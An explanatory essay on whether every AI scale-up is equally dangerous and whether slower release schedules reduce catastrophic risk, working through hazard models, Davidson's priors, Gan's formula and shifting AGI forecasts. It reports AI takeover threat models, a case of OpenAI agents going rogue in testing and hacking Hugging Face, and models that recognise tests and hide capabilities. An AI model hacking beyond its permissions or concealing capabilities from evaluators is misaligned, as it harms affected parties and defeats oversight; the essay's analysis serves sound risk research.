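# Is every AI scale-up equally dangerous, and can the timing of releases reduce the danger?

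## The argument that no release schedule makes AI safer

Every few months, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train an AI model more capable than their last, test it, have their own staff use it and then sell access to it. A scale-up is the move from one leading model to a more capable one. It can come from more computing power (compute), better methods or both. One example is OpenAI's move from GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025).

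Many researchers fear that some future scale-up will produce a model able to cause a catastrophe, for instance by taking control of vital systems from people. Nobody knows which scale-up that would be. Some developers propose releasing models in small steps and learning from each. One reply is that if nobody can see where the danger begins, no order or pace of releases avoids it.

### Basic terms

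Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's definition is slightly stricter. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans".

The threshold in this dispute is the capability level above which a model could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards or alignment failed. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access limits around the model, and alignment fails when the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model might pass the threshold before it amounts to AGI, for example if it is very skilled at breaking into computers but has little skill at anything else. A model above the threshold may still do no harm, as long as its safeguards and alignment hold.

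Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed is separate from its date, though people often confuse them. AGI could arrive in 2027 and improve slowly for years, or arrive in 2045 and far surpass humans within a week. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because only a handful of companies now work at the frontier, which makes coordination easier. They grant that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better if it were achievable.

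Training, internal use and release are separate events that can be months apart. In training, a developer runs a model over enormous amounts of data and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The capability exists from then on, regardless of who knows about it. The developer's staff test the model and use it themselves for tasks such as writing software and running experiments. Release comes later, often in stages. *Staged release*, a short essay on the practice, says that staging used to mean publishing a weaker version before the full one and using the interval to find faults. Many models now stay on their developers' servers, where customers send them requests, and staging has come to mean little more than releasing a model to a small group before a wider one. OpenAI also treats training and release as separate decisions, and wants public standards for when a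 developer should stop a training run, when it may release a model and when it should withdraw one from use.

A model can do damage before it is released. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman said afterwards that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. A later release date would not by itself have prevented the hack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke in, though slower releases may well be wise.

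### The argument and its two theses

In four lines, the argument is this:

1. Nobody knows at what capability level a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe.
2. So nobody can call one scale-up safer than another. The next may cross the threshold, and so may the one after it.
3. If development continues, some model will cross the threshold. The release schedule affects when this happens and has no bearing on whether it does.
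4. So every schedule carries the same risk.

A made-up example shows why line 3 is attractive. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is at 63, but nobody knows that. A company that gains ten points every six months crosses the threshold with its seventh model, after three and a half years. A company that gains ten points a year also crosses with its seventh model, after seven years. The slower company has delayed the crossing by three and a half years, but it ends up in the same position as the faster one, with a model past the threshold and no way to tell that it is.

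The argument contains two theses, and either can be true without the other. Thesis A is that every scale-up is equally dangerous. Thesis B is that the timing of releases cannot reduce the danger. Suppose ten scale-ups remain. If each carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe on a fast schedule and a 3 percent chance on a slow one, the total risk is about 40 percent on the fast schedule and about 26 percent on the slow one, so A is true and B is false. If nine of the ten are harmless and the last carries a 40 percent chance at any pace, B is true and A is false.

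Thesis A follows from line 2 only if two risks that nobody can rank must be equal, which is a substantial claim about probability and not a harmless rewording. Thesis B has a gap of its own, between lines 3 and 4. A catastrophe of this kind needs a model past the threshold and also a failure of its safeguards or alignment:

P(catastrophe) = P(crossing) × P(failure, given crossing)

Line 3 concerns only the first factor. If development goes on long enough, that factor is close to 1 under any schedule, so a good schedule must differ from a bad one in the second factor. To reach line 4, the argument therefore needs the unstated premise that nothing developers learn or do between releases makes failure less likely when the crossing comes. Most of the disagreement over thesis B is about this premise.

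Line 3 also has a condition, "if development continues", so the argument doesn't settle whether development should continue. Someone who accepts all four lines could conclude that caution over releases is pointless and the companies may as well hurry, or that the companies should stop scaling up altogether.

### Soares's comments on Altman's draft

Nate Soares defends the unstated premise. In early 2023 he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares commented on it passage by passage. He later published the comments, adding blunter versions where he thought the final text had missed his point.

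The draft proposed that developers keep deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to avoid a situation in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". Soares replied that continuous deployment of weak systems does not help with the one-shot problems he foresees. His comment on another passage suggests why, since he guessed there that early AGIs will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A developer can withdraw a misbehaving weak model, repair it and try again, but could not do this with a model that has taken control. In his blunter version, Soares wrote that one-shot problems require much more than deploying weak systems, and that none of the leading organisations, including OpenAI, seemed on track to acquire what was missing. He also suspected that the policy was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models stronger.

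Altman had also written that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. Soares doubted that continuous deployment would do much to smooth the sharp changes he expects. He noted that some people predict a sharp change for reasons that have almost nothing to do with anyone's deployment policy. He thought the claim that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe sounded nice in principle, but the plan he had heard for slowing takeoff was to deploy continuously and hope to learn something. He did not expect this to slow down a "foom", a sudden runaway in AI capability. OpenAI published the sentence about gradual transition unchanged.

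These comments support thesis B, but only weakly, because Soares was noting a disagreement in the margins of someone else's text and said he was not trying to argue the point about sharp changes there. He never asserts thesis A, and some of what he wrote is hard to reconcile with it. When Altman described OpenAI as increasingly cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, Soares approved and urged the company to go further and faster in that direction. That advice makes little sense if a model far from AGI is as dangerous as one close to it.

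Soares's version of thesis B is also narrow. He believed that if capability progress paused immediately, researchers would have many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on. He also pointed out that developers can learn from their existing systems by studying how they work inside, without releasing them. So he thinks the timing of scale-ups matters a great deal, and doubts only that releasing models is a good way to learn how to survive the dangerous ones.

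### Who holds which thesis

No author seems to have made the whole argument. Some people in online discussions claim that all takeoffs are equally dangerous because nobody knows which increase in compute will bring AGI, but they say so in passing and without the rest of the reasoning. The four lines above are a reconstruction from views that different people hold separately.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky come closest to thesis B, but they don't rely on thesis A. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris restates their position that even if capability grew as gradually as anyone could wish, huge problems would remain, because the problems change in kind once AIs are able to take over. On this view, one period of AI development is much more dangerous than those before it, which is nearly the opposite of thesis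 A. Shlegeris is not persuaded, because he thinks it matters whether weaker models would have shown the same strange behaviour if people had looked harder. If so, developers could have studied the problem while mistakes were still survivable.

Another case for thesis B rests on a forecast about technology. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in one place, into a world that has not prepared for it. This AI would belong to a later paradigm than today's language models. If the forecast is right, a careful series of language-model releases gives developers experience with the wrong kind of AI. The danger would again be concentrated, this time in whichever project finds the new method, and today's scale-ups would carry comparatively little of it.

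The closest argument to thesis A comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares releasing GPT-5 to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. He adds that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept at most a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time. If a 2 percent risk is tolerable for GPT-5, it is presumably tolerable for GPT-6 and every new Claude and Gemini, and the risks accumulate. If each release carries a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

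The risks are equal in that calculation because Häggström assumes a constant level of tolerance for the sake of argument. He does not claim that the models are equally dangerous, and elsewhere in the paper he implies that they are not, since he attributes the absence of disaster so far mostly to their limited capabilities. He does give good support for line 2. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so a reassuring result before release proves little. He adds that people tend to keep discovering new capabilities in frontier models for many months after release. He reasonably counts this against the tests, but it is equally a reason to think that developers learn things from use that they do not learn from testing.

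*Staged release* departs from thesis A more openly. It argues that there is little need at present to smooth the jumps between models, since few releases advance the frontier by much. But it predicts a later "danger zone" in which even fairly small advances could enable a catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opposes Thesis B. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. Under many settings of his models, the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause delays deployment without changing capability, so it can reduce danger only by giving safety work time to lower the second factor in the equation above. The course he favors is not necessarily the safest, because he also weighs the interests of people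 who might die waiting for superintelligence, and for their sake he often accepts a high probability of catastrophe. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### The opposing view and the open questions

Supporters of gradual deployment, including OpenAI, argue that releasing slightly stronger models one at a time exposes faults while they still do limited harm, and leaves time to correct them before the next release. They say that some model may still cross the threshold, but by then its developers will know more, and its safeguards and alignment will be less likely to fail.

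Part of the disagreement is about probability, namely whether not knowing the threshold makes all scale-ups equally dangerous, and whether danger comes with each gain in capability or builds up for every month a model is in use. The rest is about how AI development goes in practice. Gradual deployment works only if the steps are small enough to learn from and the lessons of one model hold for the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that each new model is an independent gamble, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect the lessons to stop holding when they matter most. Gradual deployment also does little about harm during testing or internal use, and it fails if companies ignore the warnings.

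## What an unknown threshold implies about the danger of each scale-up

According to Thesis A, every scale-up is equally dangerous because the threshold is unknown. That conclusion doesn't follow for most kinds of ignorance, because the odds of danger depend on which kind it is.

The relevant measure of a scale-up's danger is its hazard, the chance that it causes a catastrophe given that no earlier scale-up did. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe at once. Under this assumption, anyone still alive knows that every scale-up so far has stayed below the threshold.

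### A die, a mine and a bent coin

Suppose ten scale-ups lie ahead, and each is a roll of a ten-sided die on which a 1 means catastrophe. The risk is 10 percent on every roll, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. The chance of getting through all ten without a catastrophe is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Häggström's calculation, with its 2 percent risk at every release, works the same way.

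Suppose instead that a mine is buried under one of ten paving stones, and a walker must step on each stone in turn. The mine is equally likely to be under any of them, so the hazard of the first step is 1/10. If nothing happens, nine stones remain and the hazard of the next step is 1/9. After five safe steps the hazard is 1/5, and after nine it is 1. This example is closer to the original argument than the die is, because it has a single fixed threshold in an unknown place.

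In the last case, each scale-up is like a toss of a bent coin, with tails meaning catastrophe. The chance of tails is the same at every toss, but nobody knows what it is, and every value from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after n safe tosses, the estimated chance of tails on the next one is 1/(n+2). This estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/7 after five safe tosses, because each safe toss is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads.

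| | Die | Mine | Bent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of the 1st scale-up | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Hazard of the 2nd, after one safe step | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Hazard of the 6th, after five safe steps | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Hazard of the 10th, after nine safe steps | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| Chance of no catastrophe in ten | 35% | 0% | 9% |

Only the die supports thesis A, and it is the case with the least ignorance, because someone who uses it must know that the chance never changes and exactly how large it is. People who say that the threshold is unknown usually mean something more like the mine or the coin.

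The mine also shows how thesis A can seem right. Before the walk begins, all ten stones are equally likely to hide the mine. But a company deciding on its sixth scale-up has already taken five steps safely, so its hazard is 20 percent. With the die, by contrast, the hazard stays level, and the chance that catastrophe comes exactly at the tenth roll is only about 4 percent, because an earlier roll will probably have caused it.

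The mine and coin examples both rest on strong assumptions, and the hazard changes less under weaker ones. The mine's hazard rises to certainty because the walker knows that there is a mine under one of the ten stones. If there is only a 50 percent chance of that, the hazard starts at 5 percent, reaches about 7 percent at the sixth step and ends at 9 percent. The coin's hazard falls sharply because it starts implausibly high. A more plausible coin might have either a 2 percent or an 18 percent chance of tails, with both equally likely. The hazard is then 10 percent on the first toss, the same as the die's, but falls to 6.7 percent after five safe tosses. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is therefore enough to make thesis A false, even if the risk itself never changes.

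If someone is unsure about both where the threshold is and how high the risk is in general, the rise and the fall could roughly cancel for a few steps. That would be a coincidence, and anyone who relies on it needs evidence for it.

### Davidson's priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 on the bent coin. AGI is a different milestone from the threshold, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

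He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has used, and that AGI has not arrived. If each year counts as one trial under Laplace's rule of succession, then after 64 years without AGI, the person should expect a 1/66 chance of it arriving in the next year and about a 20 percent chance of it arriving by 2036.

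Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts at 50 percent. Under that rule, those present at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's report by a research group that studies AI trends.

His repair has two main parts. The forecaster chooses a more modest chance for the first trial, 1/X, and also chooses how firmly to hold to it. Davidson calls this firmness the number of virtual successes, v. After n failures, the chance at the next trial is

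v / (vX + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which X is 2 and v is 1. In Epoch AI's example, the first-trial chance is 1/100. After a hundred failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. The larger v is, the less the forecaster learns from experience. The die is the limit in which v is infinite, so a believer in thesis A would have to take no reassurance from any run of safe scale-ups, however long.

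Davidson sets v at 1. He bases the first-trial chance on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favours a figure between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year. At 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent. The 64 years without success have reduced the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. By the same reasoning, a few dozen safe scale-ups would only mildly reassure someone who initially thought the risk of each was small.

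Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers, rather than as a year, and then as a 1 percent increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. The central estimates rise to 8 percent and 15 percent, because both quantities were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many trials. His overall estimate, which blends the three definitions and allows some chance that AGI is impossible, is about 8 percent, and he finds anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

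Thesis A depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose that every 1 percent increase in compute carries the same small chance of crossing the threshold. A doubling of compute contains about 70 such increases and a tenfold jump about 231, so the tenfold jump is roughly three times as dangerous. Even with a constant risk per trial, scale-ups are equally dangerous only if they are the same size, and people would first have to agree on how to measure size.

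Epoch AI lists the assumption of a constant chance per trial as a weakness of the method. Another weakness is that the method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. That restriction was deliberate in 2021, but it makes the 8 percent figure a poor guide now to when AGI will arrive, because forecasters have much more evidence than the person in isolation.

### Spreading the odds over compute

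A related dispute concerns forecasters who claim to know roughly where the limits of the threshold lie. Suppose a forecaster is sure that 10^23 computing operations are too few to produce AGI and that 10^43 would be enough. The upper figure might come from an estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution by brute force. Forecasters commonly spread the probability evenly over the exponents between these limits, so that each tenfold increase in compute gets 5 percent. This implies a 20 percent chance that four tenfold increases from 10^23 will be enough, and a 50 percent chance that 10^33 operations will be.

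Critics find this arbitrary because they see no reason why an upper limit for one method should affect the odds for a different one. They argue that brute-force evolution is hopeless with anything near today's compute, so AGI would have to come from some other method, probably neural networks. Those might improve and then level off without reaching AGI.

The defenders answer that an even spread is only a first guess for someone who knows only the two limits. They add that when a problem has a very slow solution, people often find a much faster one, and that the running time of one method is often a useful clue to the running time of another. They accept that further evidence should change the guess. The critics' point about neural networks is such evidence, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

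Choosing the scale is a harder problem. If the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the number of operations rather than the exponents, 90 percent of it falls between 10^42 and 10^43, which makes the first ten tenfold increases practically harmless. Both spreads represent total ignorance of where the threshold lies between the limits, but they give vastly different estimates of the danger of the next scale-up. The forecaster therefore needs some knowledge of AI to choose between them, and exponents are the better choice because AI capability has tended to improve with each multiplication of compute.

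Measuring scale in orders of magnitude doesn't make every scale-up equally dangerous either. Suppose the threshold lies in one of twenty tenfold increases, each equally likely. The first increase has a 5 percent chance of crossing it. If the first ten are safe, the eleventh has a 10 percent chance.

### Whether survivors may count survival as evidence

With the bent coin, every safe scale-up is evidence that the hazard is lower. One objection is that if a catastrophe would kill everyone, anybody able to check the record will find it clean. The record would look the same whether the hazard had been 2 percent or 18 percent all along, so it seems that people can learn nothing from it.

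The objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a thousand planets each develop AI, and the hazard of every scale-up is 2 percent on half of them and 18 percent on the other half. After ten scale-ups, about 409 of the safer planets still have people on them, and about 69 of the riskier ones do. All the surviving planets have a clean record, but 86 percent of them are of the safer kind. An inhabitant who does not know which kind of planet they live on therefore has good reason to think it is the safer kind. The objection depends on survival being guaranteed on both kinds of planet, but most of the riskier planets lost everyone.

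Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and some would reject using a count of planets to draw conclusions about a single Earth with a single history. The problem also applies only to catastrophes that leave no survivors. A disaster that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, so not having seen one is ordinary evidence.

The meaning of a clean record is a bigger difficulty. So far every crossing has counted as a catastrophe, but safeguards and alignment may hold. Go back to the ten stones and suppose that the mine is old and explodes only 20 percent of the time when someone treads on it. After five quiet steps, the chance that the walker has already trodden on it is

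(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent

The chance that the mine lies under the sixth stone is about 11 percent, compared with 20 percent for a mine that always explodes. AI companies may be in a similar position. An uneventful release doesn't show whether the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe or was strong enough and the safeguards worked. Testing what the model can do may help, within the limits that Häggström describes.

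### How unknown is the timing?

These calculations all depend on how little people know, and one influential view is that they know almost nothing. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that great inventions tend to look decades away until just before they arrive, even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

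Yudkowsky argues that people judge how far off an advance is by whether they can see how to achieve it. They can't see how when it is fifty years away, and most still can't when it is two years away. After each AI breakthrough, nobody knows how many more are needed for AGI, so he expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 "until very near the end".

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75 percent responded, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm gets people moving by making it socially acceptable to react. Yudkowsky thought that no sign of approaching AGI would ever do this, because every sign would be open to argument.

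A reader's comment beneath the essay also uses a die, comparing the situation to rolling a twenty-sided one until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is another twenty rolls. The essay does not support thesis A, though, because Yudkowsky is describing what most people can see. The hazard looked constant to outsiders but not to Fermi, who, Yudkowsky says, knew how to build his reactor three months before it ran, when it still seemed half a century away to nearly everyone else.

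The record of AI forecasts since then partly supports Yudkowsky. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2047, with individual answers ranging from a few years to hundreds. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were more sceptical. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, their median was a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it rather less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

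The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an AI-driven explosion of progress in 2028. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median date for AGI moving later, to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in August 2026.

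The jump came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected it sooner than any of his co-authors, and even he had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

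Lifland and colleagues' main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of this happening by November.

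Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he now says 2028 or 2029, though he admits choosing some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 percent.

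The new dates are contested. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below even, and warns against plans that work only if it comes early or only if it comes late. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Much as Yudkowsky predicted, there are more signs that advanced AI is near, but people still disagree about them, and those best placed to judge are inside the company.

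He was less right that people would go on feeling equally uncertain. Many forecasters have moved their dates by years because they learned something about where AI stands. In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues start from the quality of AI systems' research judgement, measure how fast it is improving, and extrapolate to the superhuman level. They may have badly misjudged the distance to that level, as they did in August, but someone who tries to measure it is no longer guessing at random.

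Their figures are hard to reconcile with thesis A. A 35 to 65 percent chance over the nearly fourteen months to the end of 2027 averages between 3 and 7 percent a month, whereas the 2023 survey's 50 percent chance by 2047 averages about 3 percent a year. The two milestones are not identical, and some of the difference comes from faster progress, which fits more scale-ups into a month without making any single one more dangerous. But the forecasters also think that today's models are within a few steps of the milestone, which nobody could have said of the models of 2020. If the forecasters are even roughly right, the next few scale-ups are far more likely to cross the threshold than those of six years ago were.

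### Crossing the threshold and causing a catastrophe

Even if every scale-up had the same 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold, Thesis A would not follow, because the chance of failure after a crossing can differ. If the safeguards or alignment would fail half the time after a crossing at one scale-up and a fifth of the time at the next, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent at the first and 2 percent at the second.

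If safeguards improve too slowly, each scale-up is still more dangerous than the one before it. With the mine, the chance of crossing the threshold doubles between the first step and the sixth, so developers would have to halve the chance of failure over the same period just to keep the danger constant.

The risk estimate in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) also depends on preparation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI by the fastest and easiest route. He hopes people will take more care than that, but expects the danger to stay very high even under realistic policies.

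## Danger per step, danger per month and what slowing down changes

In the examples of the die, the mine and the bent coin, all the danger comes from the scale-ups, and the time between them has no effect. Ten rolls of a die are equally risky whether they take one year or ten. If AI were like that, slowing down would achieve nothing by itself, and thesis B would be close to the truth. But a model can also do harm between scale-ups. Slowing down raises that danger by giving the model more time to do harm, but it also gives developers more time to make the next scale-up safer.

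### Step hazard and state hazard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes step hazard from state hazard. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, including the risk of training a stronger model before anyone knows how it will behave. State hazard is the danger that accumulates each month a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more chances to go wrong and people have more chances to misuse it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economics paper about slowing AI, compares the two to the dangers of a mountain climb. Each stretch of the climb is dangerous, and so is each day spent high up, so a slower climber covers the same ground but spends more days exposed to danger.

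Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the distinction to technology as a whole. Suppose that all danger is state hazard, so that the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk at each level is then the yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. Faster progress lowers the total by shortening the time at each level, unless advanced technology never becomes safe enough, in which case catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because the same danger recurs every year until catastrophe occurs. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the last century again, and if such shocks kept happening, they would presumably fail eventually.

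Even so, the benefit of speed can be small. In one of their simulations, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden jump ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

Step hazard, also called transition risk, comes from each new advance rather than from the passing of time. The economist Charles Jones has modelled new technologies as rounds of Russian roulette, each with its own chance of catastrophe. If one round doesn't affect the next, playing them sooner changes their dates but not the total risk. Stopping for good would avoid the later rounds, but a developer who goes half as fast still faces them all, with half the step hazard each month for twice as many months.

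Thesis B is therefore exactly right if all danger is step hazard, haste does not make a step more dangerous, and safety knowledge never grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general formula allows for haste by raising the speed of progress to a power. If the power is 1, speed does not change the total hazard. If it is 2, a developer who goes half as fast faces a quarter of the hazard each month for twice as long, which halves the total. Haste might add danger in this way when it causes several untried technologies to arrive at once.

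Their case for speed assumes that everything speeds up together, including whatever keeps people safe. They give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve on their own timetable, so the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the time from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard over all time adds up to 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. AI scale-ups resemble this counterexample to the extent that laws and safety research fail to speed up along with the models.

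In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technological growth, but it does not show how fast one unusually dangerous technology should advance.

### Gan's formula

Gan combines the two kinds of hazard with the growth of safety knowledge:

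hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The symbols have these meanings:

- F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained when the frontier is at F.
- dF/dt is the speed of progress, the capability gained per month. Multiplying it by k(F) turns the step hazard into a monthly figure.
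- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which includes methods for aligning models, seeing how they work inside and testing them.
- e^(−S) is the share of the danger that remains once developers apply that knowledge. With no knowledge it is 1, and every 0.69 added to S halves it.

If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the total because a catastrophe can happen only once.

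Slowing down leaves the sum of the step hazards unchanged, lengthens the exposure to state hazard and gives S more time to grow before the stronger models arrive. The formula rests on the generous assumption that knowledge gained from weak models protects just as well against strong ones, which Gan relaxes in some of his calculations.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten scale-ups remain, each with a step hazard of 0.05. A fast developer does one every month and a slow developer does one every six months. Both do the first immediately, and each schedule includes the interval after the last scale-up, so the fast schedule lasts 10 months and the slow one lasts 60.

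| | One month apart | Six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Step hazard only | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, or 39% | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, or 39% |
| Plus state hazard of 0.005 a month | 0.50 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.55, or 42% | 0.50 + 60 × 0.005 = 0.80, or 55% |
| Plus knowledge that halves all hazard every 12 months | 0.391 + 0.038 = 0.429, or 35% | 0.165 + 0.084 = 0.249, or 22% |

Speed makes no difference in the first row. In the second row, the slow developer is worse off because the models are in use for 50 months longer and nobody has learned anything in that time.

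The sums in the third row need some explanation. A step taken t months from now has a hazard of 0.05 × 2^(−t/12). On the slow schedule the steps come at months 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 54, so their hazards add up to

0.05 × (1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + … + 0.04) = 0.05 × 3.31 = 0.165

On the fast schedule, the same sum is 0.05 × 7.82 = 0.391. State hazard shrinks at the same rate, so the slow developer's 60 months are equivalent to 16.8 months at the original hazard, which gives 16.8 × 0.005 = 0.084. The fast developer's 10 months are equivalent to 7.6, which gives 7.6 × 0.005 = 0.038.

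Slowing down reduces the danger mostly at the later scale-ups. The tenth has a hazard of 0.030 on the fast schedule and 0.002 on the slow one, because the slow developer has had four and a half years to prepare for it.

The slow schedule is safer only if knowledge grows quickly enough. With these numbers, the two schedules are equally dangerous if the hazard takes about 39 months to halve, and the fast schedule is safer if it takes longer. So even someone who knew every hazard exactly would also need to know how productive safety research is to decide whether to slow down.

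### Gan's takeoff scenario

Gan applies his formula to the part of takeoff between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan takes five of his inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability would fall to about 40 percent. There are three leading companies, and the leading country can delay for about a year before its closest rival catches up. Gan states that these figures are not estimates, and he cites lower ones from others: a forecasting group's 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers.

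Other inputs are his own assumptions. He sets half of the full-speed hazard as state hazard and half as step hazard, and puts three quarters of the total in the second half of the capability range. An equal gain in capability is therefore nine times as dangerous at the end of that range as at the beginning. This contradicts thesis A, but he assumes it rather than showing it.

Progress in the scenario also accelerates, so the second half of the capability range takes only the last three months. At full speed, the monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and grows about 250-fold, reaching 1.20 by the time the stretch is over. If the final rate lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

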